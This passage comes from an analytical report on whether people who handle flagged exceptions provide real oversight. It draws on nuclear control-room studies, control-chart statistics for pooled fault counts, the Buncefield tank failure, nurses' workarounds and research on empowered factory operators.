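Strobhar would object to putting so much weight on silent faults. He says that none of the alarm-related incidents he has examined happened because an alarm was missing, whereas excessive alarms have caused many expensive ones. His experience deserves respect, but his sample has a selection problem, because a fault that never raised an alarm is less likely to be classed as an alarm-related incident, and a fault that nobody notices won't be recorded at all.

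He is right that adding alarms is often a bad remedy. Suppose the parcel depot made its system more sensitive before the drift began, so that it flagged 180 of the 200 faulty parcels along with 3,000 sound ones. The share of faulty parcels flagged would rise from 60% to 90%, but the handler would have ten times as much work. If she was so rushed that she dealt correctly with only 60% of the faulty parcels in her queue, the depot would catch 54% of its faults, fewer than before.

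After a 1994 explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, HSE advised that a plant's ultimate safety should not depend on an operator's response to a control-system alarm. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes this advice and adds that research for HSE found that the refinery's alarm problems were widespread in industry.

### What nuclear operators do between alarms

Some operators do look for trouble without waiting for an alarm. The main evidence comes from *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant than meets the eye* (Mumaw, Roth and colleagues, 2000), which reports field studies of how operators at two nuclear plants monitor a reactor that is running normally. Both plants were in Canada (Roth, *Finishing the Interface Design*). One had an older control room with almost entirely analogue instruments, and the other had a newer one with slightly more computer technology.

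The researchers observed and interviewed operators at work, looking for techniques that no procedure described. *Operator monitoring during normal operations* (1997), an earlier paper on what appears to be the same fieldwork, reports a total of 27 operators and more than 200 hours.

Mumaw and colleagues found that the difficulty in monitoring a healthy plant was picking out the findings that mattered from a great deal of noise, and then pursuing them. Many people had assumed that operators were straining to spot a faint signal on a quiet panel, a vigilance task much like the one in Bainbridge's argument.

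*A Survey and Comparison of Human Monitoring of Complex Networks* (Su and Yurcik, 2005) reports that at any given time some component or instrument was missing, broken, working imperfectly or under repair, so operators found it hard to establish what a normal reading was. The alarms took no account of the situation, so the same alarm might appear because a component had failed or because somebody was repairing it. Operators also had trouble reading the instruments from a distance because they were so close together, and had to combine readings from different panels in their heads to work out the state of the plant.

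The operators responded by adapting the control room. They cut out meaningless changes on the displays and made important information stand out. They used the equipment to create indicators and alarms that the designers had not provided, and left themselves visible reminders. Roth calls the changes to the displays "finishing the design". The operators also gathered information away from the panels by reading logs and binders that went back several weeks, questioning colleagues at shift changes, speaking to staff out in the plant and walking around it themselves.

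By creating an alarm, an operator can turn a silent fault into a flagged one. An operator who suspected a slow leak, for example, might set a temporary alarm just below the tank's present level. The designers' alarm, set much lower, would not sound for hours. The operator would still be relying on an alarm, but one he had chosen himself because of something he had noticed or guessed.

Some evidence suggests that these habits survive the move from older control rooms, where an operator could take in a whole wall of dials at a glance, to computer-based ones. In *How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain?*, Vicente, Roth and Mumaw (2001) later observed 11 operators for about 88 hours in a computer-based control room. The operators used many of the same strategies, although they usually had to carry them out in different ways.

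Simulator research supports the same conclusion. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000) describes a study in which six crews of two professional operators each completed 16 trials in a full simulator in Norway. The researchers varied how the alarms appeared and how many the system filtered out. Every crew detected the disturbances and handled them effectively, regardless of the alarm design. The researchers concluded that all the designs were fairly good, that the crews had plenty of other information, and that the crews adapted how they gathered it to each design. Filtering out about 75% of the alarms did not deprive the operators of anything they considered important.

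These crews knew they were being tested, and the disturbances raised alarms because the experiment was about alarm systems. The experiment shows that good operators don't depend on any particular arrangement of alarms, but not how they would do without alarms.

The field studies have a related weakness, because they describe how operators search but not how many silent faults the operators found or missed. An observer in the control room usually couldn't have known about a fault that everyone missed. Nuclear operators put so much effort into looking that they very likely notice some silent faults, but the share could be 10% or 70%. Researchers could measure it by seeding faults, which means introducing known faults on purpose. Atkinson points out that nobody should disturb a hazardous process merely to study alarms, so for plants like these, researchers would have to seed the faults in a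 simulator.

### Operators who search and handlers who wait

The nuclear studies contradict Bainbridge less than they seem to. Her half-hour limit applies to a display on which very little happens, whereas the nuclear operators had a lot happening and gave themselves more to do. She also remarked that people running a process by hand notice odd behaviour in the readings they use for control, but may be just as poor at noticing changes elsewhere. In the Idaho experiment, too, the people already working the pumps coped best when one failed. People seem to notice unflagged faults mainly in things they are working with, and telling someone to watch a screen seems to achieve little.

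An exception handler works from a queue, so she may know her cases well and still learn nothing about the ones the system let through. The nuclear operators, by contrast, were responsible for the state of the whole plant and could look at any instrument in the room without waiting for an alarm. They knew the plant well enough to expect particular readings, so an ordinary number could strike them as wrong. They could also leave the panel to find out more.

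The two jobs also differ in how much time they leave to look for unflagged problems. If the parcel handler needs a minute and a half for each of her 300 parcels, the queue takes seven and a half hours. Even with a nuclear operator's knowledge and curiosity, she would have almost no time to look at a parcel that nobody had flagged. The depot would have to reduce her workload before it could reasonably expect her to look for such parcels.

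The premise that handlers see mainly flagged cases therefore holds for people who receive their work as a queue. It also holds for someone who reviews only the actions that a monitor escalates from an AI agent, because the monitor will not escalate a silent defect in the agent's code. It is wrong about the nuclear operators in these studies, and probably about operators elsewhere who have similar knowledge, access and time.

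A job title doesn't reliably show which kind of work someone does. A control-room operator who faces 30 alarms a minute is working through a queue, whatever the other screens show. A factory operator who changes a setting before any alarm sounds is doing some searching, as a few of the tyre operators did. Companies may already have the data to distinguish the two. *Managing the unexpected* mentions earlier research that judged operators' workload partly from how they moved between process displays. The same records could show how often an operator opens a page for equipment that has no active alarm. If that almost never happens, the site should assume that its operators will miss faults that raise no alarm.

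## Recurring faults that nobody adds up

A systemic fault can escape notice even when the system flags every case it affects. Each flag goes to whoever is on duty, who clears the case and moves on to the next. If different people handle the cases on different days, each may remember a few without anyone realising that they share a cause. The argument against counting exception handling as oversight depends on this happening often.

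### Chronic losses and common causes

*Visualizing the Effects of Chronic Versus Sporadic Losses in Manufacturing Industries* (Bengtsson, Alm and Tjulin, 2022) summarises how the Japanese maintenance expert Seiichi Nakajima divided a factory's lost production into sporadic and chronic losses. A sporadic loss is rare and obvious, such as a machine breaking down, and is remedied by restoring whatever changed. A chronic loss happens often, but each occurrence is small and easy for an operator to fix, so supervisors rarely hear about it.

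Chronic losses tend to have several causes, and they often persist after somebody has fixed one cause. People also get used to them and may stop regarding them as losses. Nakajima thought that detecting them required comparing how the machine runs with how it would run in the best conditions. Comparing this month with last month won't reveal a fault that was present in both.

Bengtsson and colleagues use an invented machine that runs three shifts a day to show how small losses add up. It breaks down 16 times in a year, once for 24 hours, and loses 90 hours in total to these breakdowns. It also has five kinds of minor stoppage, none longer than 12 minutes, which take up about 12 minutes of an average eight-hour shift. Over the year, these minor stoppages total 140 hours.

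People's impressions of totals like these are unreliable. In an earlier survey at a car-industry plant, which Bengtsson and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents believed the plant had logged more lost time for missing material than for tool changes and quality checks. It had logged almost four times as many hours for tool changes and checks as for missing material. Waiting for material is presumably easier to remember than changing a tool.

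The American statistician Walter Shewhart approached the same problem by studying variation in a process, and W. Edwards Deming developed Shewhart's ideas into advice for managers. A special cause of variation is specific to one worker, machine or event. A common cause belongs to the system and affects everyone who works in it. These terms describe where the cause of a loss lies. They overlap a good deal with Nakajima's terms, though his describe how the loss looks from the factory floor.

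Deming's *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (1975) attributes about 85% of trouble to common causes, and Quality Magazine quotes him putting the figure at 94%. Both figures are estimates from his experience as a consultant, so they are evidence of little more than what he believed.

His examples are more useful. The operators at a small shoe factory were spending much of their time rethreading their sewing machines, and the owner blamed their inexperience and carelessness. A few tests showed that the cause was the cheap thread he had been buying. The lost machine time had cost him hundreds of times what he saved on it. Rethreading solved each operator's immediate problem, but the clue to the cause was that every machine had the same problem, which an operator could notice only by looking beyond her own. In a small workshop she could perhaps have done so, but handlers who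 work different shifts can't watch each other's work.

Deming also describes a trucking company whose policy was to treat every mistake as a one-off. Its drivers made mistakes such as signing for ten cartons and collecting nine. Each time, the company sent the driver the same letter, whether the mistake was his first that year or his fifteenth.

Deming counted 617 mistakes by 150 drivers in a year, an average of 4.1 each. If the mistakes had been spread among the drivers at random, hardly anyone would have made 12 or more. Seven drivers had, and they accounted for 18% of the total. Most of the letters had therefore gone to drivers with ordinary records. Even the seven turned out to have had unusually hard routes or high mileage. The company had sent hundreds of letters without learning any of this, because each letter concerned a single mistake.

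From cases like these, Deming concluded how work should be divided between workers and management. A worker whose results stay within their usual range should leave the process alone. Looking for a special reason behind every defect would waste his time, and adjusting the machine after each one would make the results more variable. But management must work to reduce the variation that remains. On this view, a handler who clears a jam without asking why it happened may be doing her job properly, as long as someone else is investigating the cause.

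### How many jams it takes to see a change

Suppose ten handlers at a large parcel depot split 100 jams a day evenly. A bad software update raises the total to 130, so each handler gets 13 instead of ten.

Whether 13 is a lot depends on how much her count normally varies. If jams occur independently and at a steady average rate, which is the simplest assumption, the daily count follows the Poisson distribution. Its variance equals its mean, as Iowa State University's course notes *Control Charts for Counts (Attributes Data) Part 2* (2015) explain. The standard deviation, a measure of how far a day's count typically falls from the average, is therefore the square root of the average. That is √10, or about 3.2, for one handler and √100, or 10, for the whole depot.

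| Who counts, and for how long | Usual number of jams | Standard deviation | Jams after the update | Rise in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One handler, one day | 10 | 3.2 | 13 | 0.9 |
| One handler, five days | 50 | 7.1 | 65 | 2.1 |
| One handler, ten days | 100 | 10 | 130 | 3.0 |
| All ten handlers, one day | 100 | 10 | 130 | 3.0 |

A handler gets 13 or more jams on about one ordinary day in five, so she has no reason to think anything is wrong. If a manager asked all ten handlers at the end of the day whether they had noticed anything odd, they could all honestly say no. But the depot as a whole gets 130 or more jams on only about one ordinary day in 400.

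Shewhart's control chart, which plots such counts over time, conventionally signals a special cause when a count is more than three standard deviations from the average. For the pooled record, that level is 130. Because the count still varies after the update, it has about an even chance of reaching 130 on the first day, and a nearly 90% chance of reaching it on at least one of the first three days.

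One handler could get as far by herself in about ten days if she kept an exact running count and happened to start it on the day of the update. What matters is how many jams the count covers, whoever does the counting. If a count would normally contain *n* jams and the rate rises by a fraction *r*, then

rise in standard deviations = *r* × √*n*

A 30% rise in jams reaches three standard deviations once the expected count is 100. A 10% rise does so once the expected count is 900, which the depot would normally reach in nine days and one handler in 90 working days, or about four months.

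Few people count their jams for four months, and memory is a poor substitute for a count. *Retrospective evaluation of an intervention based on training sessions*, a study of control charts in hospitals, notes that people looking at a series of figures focus on the most extreme and most recent ones. It also mentions a randomised trial in which using control charts was associated with fewer adverse outcomes of surgery, which is some reason to think the charts improve what people do as well as what they notice.

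Real jams are unlikely to follow the Poisson distribution exactly. For example, one torn box may jam a belt three times. If the standard deviation of the depot's daily total were 20, a rise of 30 would be only 1.5 standard deviations, and it would take about four days of pooled records to detect. The statistician Donald Wheeler, in *What About Charts for Count Data?*, warns that limits based on a wrong theory will also be wrong. He prefers to calculate them from the day-to-day changes in the counts.

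Wheeler also points out that two counts are comparable only if the events counted had the same opportunity to occur. A busy Monday brings more parcels and so more jams, just as high mileage may have given some of Deming's drivers more chances to make mistakes. Adding up the ten handlers' counts evens out individual luck but doesn't correct for a busy Monday, which affects all of them. The depot would do better to count jams per thousand parcels.

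A more serious objection is that the calculation treats all jams as alike. Suppose that all 30 extra jams involve padded envelopes, which normally cause only five of the depot's 100 jams. A handler would usually see one envelope jam every other day, and three or more in a day only about once in 70 days. After the update, she would see three or more on about two days out of three. She could easily notice that within the week without writing anything down. The case for pooling is therefore strongest when a fault adds a little to several ordinary kinds of jam, and much weaker when its effect is easy to notice.

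Pooling the counts also doesn't guarantee that a long-standing fault will show up. The update counts as a special cause on Shewhart's chart because it arrived on a particular day, even though the fault is systemic. If nobody acts, and someone later recalculates the limits from recent data, 130 becomes the new average and the chart gives no signal until a day with about 165 jams. Likewise, a badly designed bend that has caused 60 jams a day since the depot opened would never trigger a signal. To find it, somebody would have to sort the jams by place or type, or ask, as Nakajima suggested, how many there ought to be.

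### Lost hours on a gear machine

In the invented depot, the handlers' counts exist and only need adding up, but in a real factory many stoppages are never logged. Bengtsson and colleagues, who all work at Volvo Construction Equipment, studied this at an unnamed plant with about 750 employees and 400 machines. Its operators record lost time by hand, on paper or directly into a computer.

The researchers chose one lathe from a group of machines that makes gears. They asked two operators and two team leaders to name every kind of minor stoppage from the past year and to estimate how often it happened and how long it lasted. The four named eight. The door failed to close at the first attempt four or five times a shift, which delayed work by about ten seconds each time. The operator's screen froze two or three times a month.

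Three other faults made up about 90% of the total, by the paper's figures. Metal chips and dirt covered a sensor inside the machine, and the outgoing conveyor lost its signal at two different points. Each fault happened about once a shift and took 5 to 15 minutes to fix.

That total was 319.4 hours a year, or almost 40 full shifts. The operators had logged only 106.2 hours of disturbances on the machine over the same period. The estimate surprised the operators and team leaders, even though they had supplied all the figures behind it. They knew that the sensor got dirty and how long it took to clean, but apparently nobody had multiplied that time by the number of shifts in a year. At the chip plant, operators and managers disagreed about how much of the work consisted of disturbances, but here even the people clearing the stoppages had not realized how much time they took.

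The missing 213 hours should not all count as a failure to log. The estimate covers one machine, which was more troublesome than others in its group, and it rests on four people's memories. The two totals also measure slightly different things, because the plant's log follows the bottleneck, the machine holding up production, which changes with the type of gear. When another machine is the bottleneck, the log leaves out stoppages on this one and includes time lost further down the line.

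On the other hand, the researchers used the lower figure whenever someone gave a range, and they assumed three shifts although the group had been working four. People may well exaggerate stoppages that annoy them, so it is hard to tell whether the total is too high or too low. But if the dirty sensor alone stopped the machine for ten minutes a shift, the machine lost 115 hours a year under the paper's assumptions, more than for all the disturbances in the log combined. I would not rely much on the exact size of the gap, but some of it is probably real.

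Automatic logging would catch more of the stoppages, though Bengtsson and colleagues point out that an operator still has to classify many of them before anyone can find the cause.

### The stuck gauge at Buncefield

The recurring fault at Buncefield was much rarer and much more dangerous than a dirty sensor. Tank 912, which could hold six million litres, returned to service on 31 August 2005 after maintenance, and its level gauge stuck 14 times between then and the explosion on 11 December. The supervisors, who were the depot's control-room operators, sometimes freed the gauge themselves and sometimes called in the maintenance contractor, Motherwell Control Systems.

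According to the COMAH Competent Authority, the site's defect log did not show that the gauge had stuck 14 times, and the operations manager did not know how often it stuck. Faults were especially likely to go unlogged when someone cleared the symptoms quickly.

If two of the eight supervisors were on duty at any time, as on the night of the explosion, each would have been present for three or four of the 14 occasions, or about one a month. That is often enough to be a nuisance, but it feels very different from 14 times in 102 days.

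Even without a control chart, it was clear that 14 times was too many. If a sound gauge sticks once a year on average, the chance of its sticking three or more times in 102 days is about 0.3%, on the same Poisson assumption as before. Somebody should have taken the gauge apart by the third time. Motherwell's staff were well placed to suspect a fault because they kept returning to the same gauge, but they never asked why. On other occasions, the supervisors freed it without them.

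The last protection against overfilling was an independent switch, which Motherwell had installed on the tank in July 2004. Raising the switch's test lever set off the alarm, to prove that the circuit worked, and returning the lever to horizontal put the switch back in service. If the lever dropped below horizontal, the switch could not respond to a rising level. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever in place.

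The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had not made the padlock's purpose clear, and Motherwell's staff left it off, apparently because they thought it was there to prevent tampering. A periodic test could therefore succeed and leave the switch disabled. Nothing signalled the fault, and a complete record of successful tests would only have made the switch look more reliable.

Petrol began to flow into Tank 912 at 18:50 on Saturday 10 December. When the gauge stuck, the tank's window was at or near the back of the stack on the supervisors' screen. There is evidence that the supervisors were also confused about which pipeline was filling which tank. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in the pipeline rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. More than 250,000 litres escaped before the vapour ignited. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed nobody. Casualties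 might have been worse if the nearby industrial estate had been busier, but it was early on a Sunday.

The supervisors largely knew that the gauge had a systemic fault, and they were finding ways to work around it. One asked for a back-up switch because the gauging system was becoming unreliable. They also brought a small alarm clock into the control room, partly to remind themselves when tanks were nearly full. They could have logged a defect every time the gauge stuck, although workers often have reasons for not reporting such things.

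They could not reasonably have known what the padlock was for, because nobody had told anyone at the site. They also could not see the flow rate in that pipeline, which other people controlled from elsewhere.

The rest was information that the organisation could have collected but didn't. The supervisors knew some of it, some was in whatever they had logged, and the contractor had some. No one had the job of putting it together. Senior managers had no system for monitoring whether the safety equipment was reliable, and the auditors checked that procedures existed but not that anyone followed them. Later versions of the gauging software could also raise an alarm when a tank's level didn't match the filling data, which would have flagged the stuck gauge.

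The COMAH Competent Authority believes that a thorough defect log, properly scrutinised by senior management, would have revealed how vulnerable the tanks were. It probably would have, but managers might still not have acted. In a blog post on the civil trial, Brazier (2009) reports that the court heard of a near miss at the site in August 2003, when a tank gauge stuck. By early April 2004 people at the depot knew that the old independent switch on Tank 912 was not working, yet the tank stayed in use for about three months until a new switch arrived. Another busy petrol tank had run without a working switch for at least nine months. A full count of the gauge's failures would have helped only if someone reading it had been willing to take a tank out of service at a depot already short of space.

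## Clearing a fault or removing its cause on the factory floor

The third premise of the argument is that exception handlers clear cases without addressing their causes. That was true of the stuck gauge at Buncefield, but one case doesn't show how common this is. A study of hospital nurses measured how often people go beyond the immediate fix, and several studies of factory operators looked at what happens when a company gives them the training and authority to do more.

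### Problems that nurses work around

A nurse on a night shift ran out of clean linen for her patients' beds, so she took some from another unit. Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, call this first-order problem solving. The worker gets what she needs to finish the task but does nothing about why it was missing. In second-order problem solving, she also acts on the cause, for instance by telling the department that supplies the linen. First-order problem solving is much the same as clearing, and second-order problem solving is an attempt at correcting, which may fail.

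In a study unrelated to automation, Tucker and Edmondson observed 26 nurses at nine hospitals for 239 hours and saw 194 failures, or six to seven in every eight hours. Of these, 166 were problems, meaning that something a nurse needed was missing, late or broken, or that something was in her way. For 93% of the problems, the nurses did only what was needed to continue the patient's care. They went further in only 7%, about a dozen cases, even though the researchers counted any attempt to draw attention to the problem as going further.

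In one of those cases, an inexperienced intensive-care nurse had moved a sleeping two-year-old to the cancer ward in a specialised bed that should have stayed behind. When intensive care asked for the bed, the cancer nurse could have just sent it back, but she also rang the intensive-care manager to explain what had happened, so that the manager could talk to the new nurse. She began by saying she didn't want to get anyone into trouble.

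Most of the problems were simple, such as ordinary meals arriving for diabetic patients. The nurses also seemed to care about their work. Nine of the ten whom the researchers watched for a whole shift stayed afterwards without pay, for an average of 45 minutes, to finish looking after their patients.

Tucker and Edmondson put much of the blame on time pressure. The units had so little spare staff that a nurse who stopped to trace a problem took time away from her patients. Seven of nine nurses also said they felt gratified when they worked around an obstacle, and 70% of those interviewed believed their manager expected them to deal with daily disruptions by themselves. When they needed help, they tended to ask people they were close to, as they did for 42% of the problems, instead of the people best placed to fix the cause. This protected a nurse's reputation and spared her a conversation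 with a bad-tempered doctor, but the person who could have prevented the problem never heard about it.

These workarounds took an average of 33 minutes of an eight-hour shift, which left even less time to look into causes. Some also moved the problem elsewhere, since the unit that lost its linen might now run short. The supervisors at Buncefield coped in a similar way when they brought an alarm clock into the control room.

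A cause can still get reported when the rate per case is low. If every nurse who met a particular problem had a 7% chance of raising it, independently of the others, the chance that somebody had raised it would be 52% after ten occurrences and 77% after 20. A weekly shortage would occur 20 times in less than five months. The chances are unlikely to be independent, though, because if nurses regard a problem as part of the job, probably none of them will report it. Nurses also give up when nothing comes of their suggestions. One said that colleagues on her floor used to propose changes, but "now no one bothers trying".

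Tucker and Edmondson mostly chose hospitals with a reputation for excellent nursing, so ordinary hospitals probably do no better. The sample is uneven, since one small hospital supplied a third of the observation time and another only 90 minutes. An observer who follows a nurse for one shift may also miss a complaint she makes at a staff meeting the next week, so the true share of second-order responses could be somewhat higher than 7%.

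How far the result applies to factories is less clear. An operator can leave a machine idle while he looks for a cause, though this reduces output, but a nurse can't leave a patient to do the same. Most of the nurses' problems also began outside their own unit. In 91% of cases, the problem resulted from a breakdown in passing information or materials to the nurse. She had no control over the laundry or the pharmacy, whereas a machine operator is right next to whatever has gone wrong.

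This may explain a disagreement about empowerment, the policy of giving front-line workers more responsibility. Tucker and Edmondson are wary of it because hospitals that empower nurses also tend to withdraw the managers who could have taken a problem to another department. Researchers at the University of Sheffield found that giving machine operators more responsibility had good results.

### Operators who took over the repairs

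*Advanced manufacturing technology, work design, and performance* (Wall, Corbett and colleagues, 1990) compared two ways of dividing the work around a computer-controlled machine. Under specialist control, which was more common at the time, operators run and watch the machine, and engineers or other specialists deal with its problems. Under operator control, operators deal with most problems themselves.

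The researchers followed operators of computer-controlled assembly machines through a change from specialist to operator control. Downtime, the time a machine stands idle because of a fault, fell most for high-variance systems, which run least predictably. The operators also found their work more satisfying and felt under less pressure, which is a little surprising because they had taken on more work.

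Less downtime doesn't necessarily mean that the operators were reaching causes, because it can fall in two ways:

downtime = number of stops × average length of a stop

Suppose a machine stops 40 times a week for 15 minutes each time, and nine of those minutes go on waiting for an engineer.

| | Stops per week | Minutes per stop | Minutes lost per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers do the repairs | 40 | 15 | 600 |
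| Operators do the same repairs without waiting | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Operators prevent 24 of the stops, and engineers repair the rest | 16 | 15 | 240 |

The company would save six hours a week either by clearing faults faster or by removing their cause. But if operators only clear faults faster, every fault still happens as often as before.

The Sheffield group tried to separate the two explanations in a further analysis, published in 1991. It used downtime data on computer-controlled machines whose operators had been trained in basic maintenance and fault correction. If the benefit came only from not waiting for engineers, stops should have become shorter but no less frequent. If the operators were using their knowledge to prevent faults, there should have been fewer stops. The results clearly supported the prevention explanation.

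Parker (1994), in *Towards a new approach to job design research within modern manufacturing*, a thesis from the same Sheffield unit, cites this analysis and the group's 1992 study of a robotics system as evidence that operators with more control learn to anticipate and prevent faults. Parker also describes an argument that this happens because operator control preserves a "learning link" between the people who notice that a process has deviated and the people who correct it. Under specialist control, the operator sees what the machine was doing before it stopped and the engineer sees which repair worked, so neither has all the information needed to work out the cause.

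However, an operator can prevent a stop without removing its cause. If he knows that a feeder clogs after two hours, he can brush it out every 90 minutes. The stops cease, but the feeder still clogs just as easily, and the stops will return when he goes on holiday unless he has told someone about the brushing. If he instead gets the company to fit a different feeder, he has corrected the fault. The count of stops would be the same in both cases. The Sheffield studies are therefore good evidence against the idea that handlers can only react to the case in front of them, but we can't tell from them how many systemic faults the operators removed for good.

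### Later evidence on operator control

Leach, Jackson and Wall (2001), in *Realizing the potential of empowerment*, studied operators of complex technology whose performance had not improved as expected after they gained more responsibility for managing faults. The problem appeared to be a lack of feedback, so the researchers arranged for them to get specific, timely information about the faults they could correct themselves. The operators then called out engineers less often, the number of call-outs kept falling over time, and the machines spent more of their time in use.

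The operators reported no change in motivation, but they said that knowledge was spreading more widely among them and that expensive mistakes had become less likely. They seem to have been willing all along but to have lacked the information. The nurses also lacked information, since a nurse who borrows linen seldom learns whether the shortage was a single late delivery or happens every Thursday.

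The benefit also seems to depend on the kind of work. Wall, Cordery and Clegg (2002), in *Empowerment, Performance, and Operational Uncertainty*, argue that the effect of empowerment depends on how uncertain the operation is, and that companies are wrong to treat it as a universal solution. An operator's experience is worth much more when a machine fails in many ways that nobody has fully described than when it fails in one well-understood way, for which a written instruction will do nearly as well as the operator's judgement.

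Ryu, Neubert and Gonzalez‐Mulé (2022), in *Putting the team in the driver's seat*, found a similar pattern when they combined the results of many studies of teams. Teams with more autonomy performed better, but the effect was weaker when their tasks were routine. This is encouraging for exception handlers, because exceptions are the least routine part of an automated operation. The support is only indirect, though, because the analysis covered team performance in general, not the removal of faults. *How work redesign interventions affect performance* (2019), a review of 55 studies, also provides only indirect support. It found good overall evidence that redesigning work improves performance, with the most promising evidence for individuals.

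The direct evidence that operators prevent faults is narrower. Toby Wall took part in all the Sheffield studies of downtime and supervised Parker's thesis. The machines in the 1990 study stood alone, so a fault in one probably had its cause nearby. On a modern line, dozens of machines and several computer systems pass work to one another, so an operator may be far from the cause of the stop he is handling.

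### Who does what when a Toyota line stops

Toyota's principle of jidoka has four steps: detect the abnormality, stop, fix the immediate condition, then investigate the root cause and install a countermeasure. The idea goes back to Sakichi Toyoda, whose family later founded the car company and who designed a loom that stopped by itself when a thread broke or ran out. An exception handler who only clears faults does the third step but not the fourth.

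Sensors and switches carry out the first two steps on an automated line, and workers do so on a manual one. According to the Lean Enterprise Institute, a worker who finds a problem pulls an overhead cord or pushes a button, and the line stops at the end of the work cycle if nobody can fix it before then. A supervisor or other designated helper comes at once and deals with the immediate fault.

It is less obvious who carries out the fourth step. *Equipment Maintenance and TPS*, an interview about the Toyota Production System, suggests that specialists do much of this work, although visitors who notice the cord may assume that the workers who pull it also remove the causes. The interviewee, identified only as Tom, says outsiders see superficial things such as standardised work charts and miss why the machines work so well. He gives much of the credit to production engineers, tooling engineers,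 machine builders and maintenance staff. He admits that his background biases him, but it makes sense that a company would need people who know how to build a machine if it wants to change one.

Without the authority to pull the cord, a worker who sees a defect has to let it pass down the line. The Lean Enterprise Institute contrasts jidoka with mass production, where producers try to keep their lines running even when they know about a defect. But the line can restart once somebody has fixed the immediate fault, while investigating its cause may take much longer. Whether the worker's stop leads to a correction of that cause depends on what the engineers and managers do next.

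Managers have a strong incentive to deal with a machine that keeps jamming if the factory holds little stock between stages. Parker explains that traditional factories accommodate unreliable machines by keeping a stock of half-finished goods, so that the next stage can carry on when a machine stops. Just-in-time production, another part of Toyota's system, aims to get rid of both the stock and the problems that made it necessary. With little stock, a machine that keeps jamming soon holds up every later stage.

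The same arrangement could also have the opposite effect. An operator whose jam is about to leave the next stage without parts has a strong reason to restart the machine as quickly as possible. The pressure leads to correction only if somebody has the job of going back to fix the cause once the line is moving again; otherwise, operators may just clear jams faster.

Companies that copy Toyota's methods don't always give their workers more say. Parker studied a company that introduced kaizen, a programme of continuous improvement, without giving shop-floor employees more control over their jobs. She measured how they saw their work, including which problems they regarded as their own, and found no change. Employees at another company took a broader view of their jobs after it reorganised production around its products and gave them more autonomy. In a more traditional factory, one operator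 told her that "once I've done my job then its on to the next person".

These findings are about attitudes, and someone can feel responsible for a problem without being able to solve it. But Parker also found that, in the settings with more autonomy, employees who took a broader view tended to get higher ratings from their supervisors and higher skill scores. Asking people to suggest improvements without changing their jobs seems unlikely to achieve much.

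### Causes that operators cannot reach

In a handbook on minor stoppages, Suehiro writes that operators can seldom tackle the causes alone. Someone who notices that a machine keeps stopping should instead submit a proposal describing the problem, so that the department or the whole factory can take it up officially. This limits the operator's part to detecting the fault, which someone else then corrects.

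Suehiro's method shows why removing a fault's cause is hard to fit in between jams. After initial planning, the team measures the mean time between failures, the average time the machine runs before it stops. It then studies how the equipment is supposed to work, cleans and inspects all the related parts, and watches the stoppages closely as they happen. The team forms hypotheses about the mechanism that produces the stoppages, verifies them, and tries improvements, repeating the cycle as necessary. Finally, it follows up to make sure the improvement lasts.

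Mean time between failures is a good measure because clearing faults faster doesn't change it. If a machine jams after every 45 minutes of running, the figure is the same whether each jam takes ten minutes to clear or two. It improves only when something delays or prevents the next failure.

This kind of investigation takes longer than a single stop. An operator who thinks that a part jams because of dust has to clean off the dust and see whether the jams become less frequent, which may take days. If another shift adjusts the feed pressure in the meantime, he cannot tell whether the cleaning helped, so he also needs some control over what his colleagues do to the machine.

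Suehiro's opinion comes from consulting for companies such as Hitachi, and a consultant has some interest in believing that operators need help. But other evidence also suggests that causes are hard to find in computer-controlled equipment. *Investigating Downtime and Trouble-Shooting in Computer-Controlled Production Systems* describes failure data that support the common complaint that machines are hard to maintain largely because failures are hard to trace through the computers that control them. Wilch and colleagues attribute the difficulty of finding root causes partly to operators' insufficient training and experience.

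Suehiro and the Sheffield researchers disagree less than they seem to. The Sheffield operators had training in basic maintenance, and the faults they prevented were presumably ones that basic maintenance can prevent, such as dirt, wear and poor adjustment. Suehiro writes about persistent stoppages in sophisticated equipment, which may need a new part or a design change. Many factories will have both kinds of fault. The dirty sensor on the gear machine might need only a better cleaning routine, but if chips reach it because of where the designer put it, cleaning it every shift will not keep them away.

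### What turns clearing into correcting

The premise is accurate for handlers who can't reach the source of their problems and have neither the time nor a channel to get anyone else to act, but it is wrong about operators like those in the Sheffield studies. These were the same kinds of people doing the same kinds of work before and after the change, so the difference comes from how the company designed the job.

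The most useful permission is to change whatever causes the fault. An operator who may adjust, clean and repair his own machine can remove some causes himself. The operators at the tyre and chip plants had less scope to do this. When the cause lies elsewhere, the handler needs to be entitled to the time of someone who can change it. A suggestion box doesn't provide that if nobody has to answer the suggestions. Tucker and Edmondson found that managers were more likely to hear about problems when they were present on the unit, and they recommend that managers be available for at least part of every shift. They also think employees must be able to mention failures without fear of ridicule or punishment.

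Handlers need to know how the machine works and what happened after they restarted it. The operators whom Leach and colleagues studied already had the responsibility, and performance improved when they received better information. Providing this information is easier than redesigning a job, because most automated machines record their own stops. Two operators could both learn something about the cause of an alarm from a screen showing that one's usual remedy lasted ten minutes and the other's lasted two days.

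Time is probably the hardest of these to provide, because setting it aside reduces output immediately and the benefit comes later, though the loss can be modest. Suppose a machine loses 600 minutes a week to stops, and the company sets aside two hours a week for an operator and an engineer to study them while the machine stands idle. To break even, they would have to prevent a fifth of the lost time, or eight of the 40 weekly stops in the earlier example. If each cause they remove stays removed, they can work on another the following week. The nurses never got this far because their workarounds took up the time they might have used to remove the causes.

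### Faults that stop nothing

None of this shows that operators who prevent stoppages can also find silent faults. Downtime measures only faults that stop the machine. If a drill keeps running but cuts every hole half a millimetre too far to the left, the error adds no downtime. The downtime figures could be the same whether an operator noticed and corrected the error or missed it for a year.

Some ways of preventing stops even create silent faults. On a tyre-building machine, for example, an operator could reduce alarms by widening the tolerance on the sensor that checks whether the rubber is straight. The machine would stop less often because it let more crooked layers through. There is no evidence that the Sheffield operators did this, but a company that rewards people for low downtime should also check the quality of what they make.

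Jidoka may make it harder for workers to find faults that don't stop the machine. Because a machine stops by itself when its sensors detect a fault, the worker no longer has to keep checking that it is running normally, and can look after several machines at once. Parker cites a 1987 account of Toyota operators who looked after up to 16. This is a sensible use of people's time if the sensors detect the faults that matter. But someone who divides a shift between 16 machines will mostly go to the ones that have stopped, and will have little chance to notice that a running machine is making bad parts.

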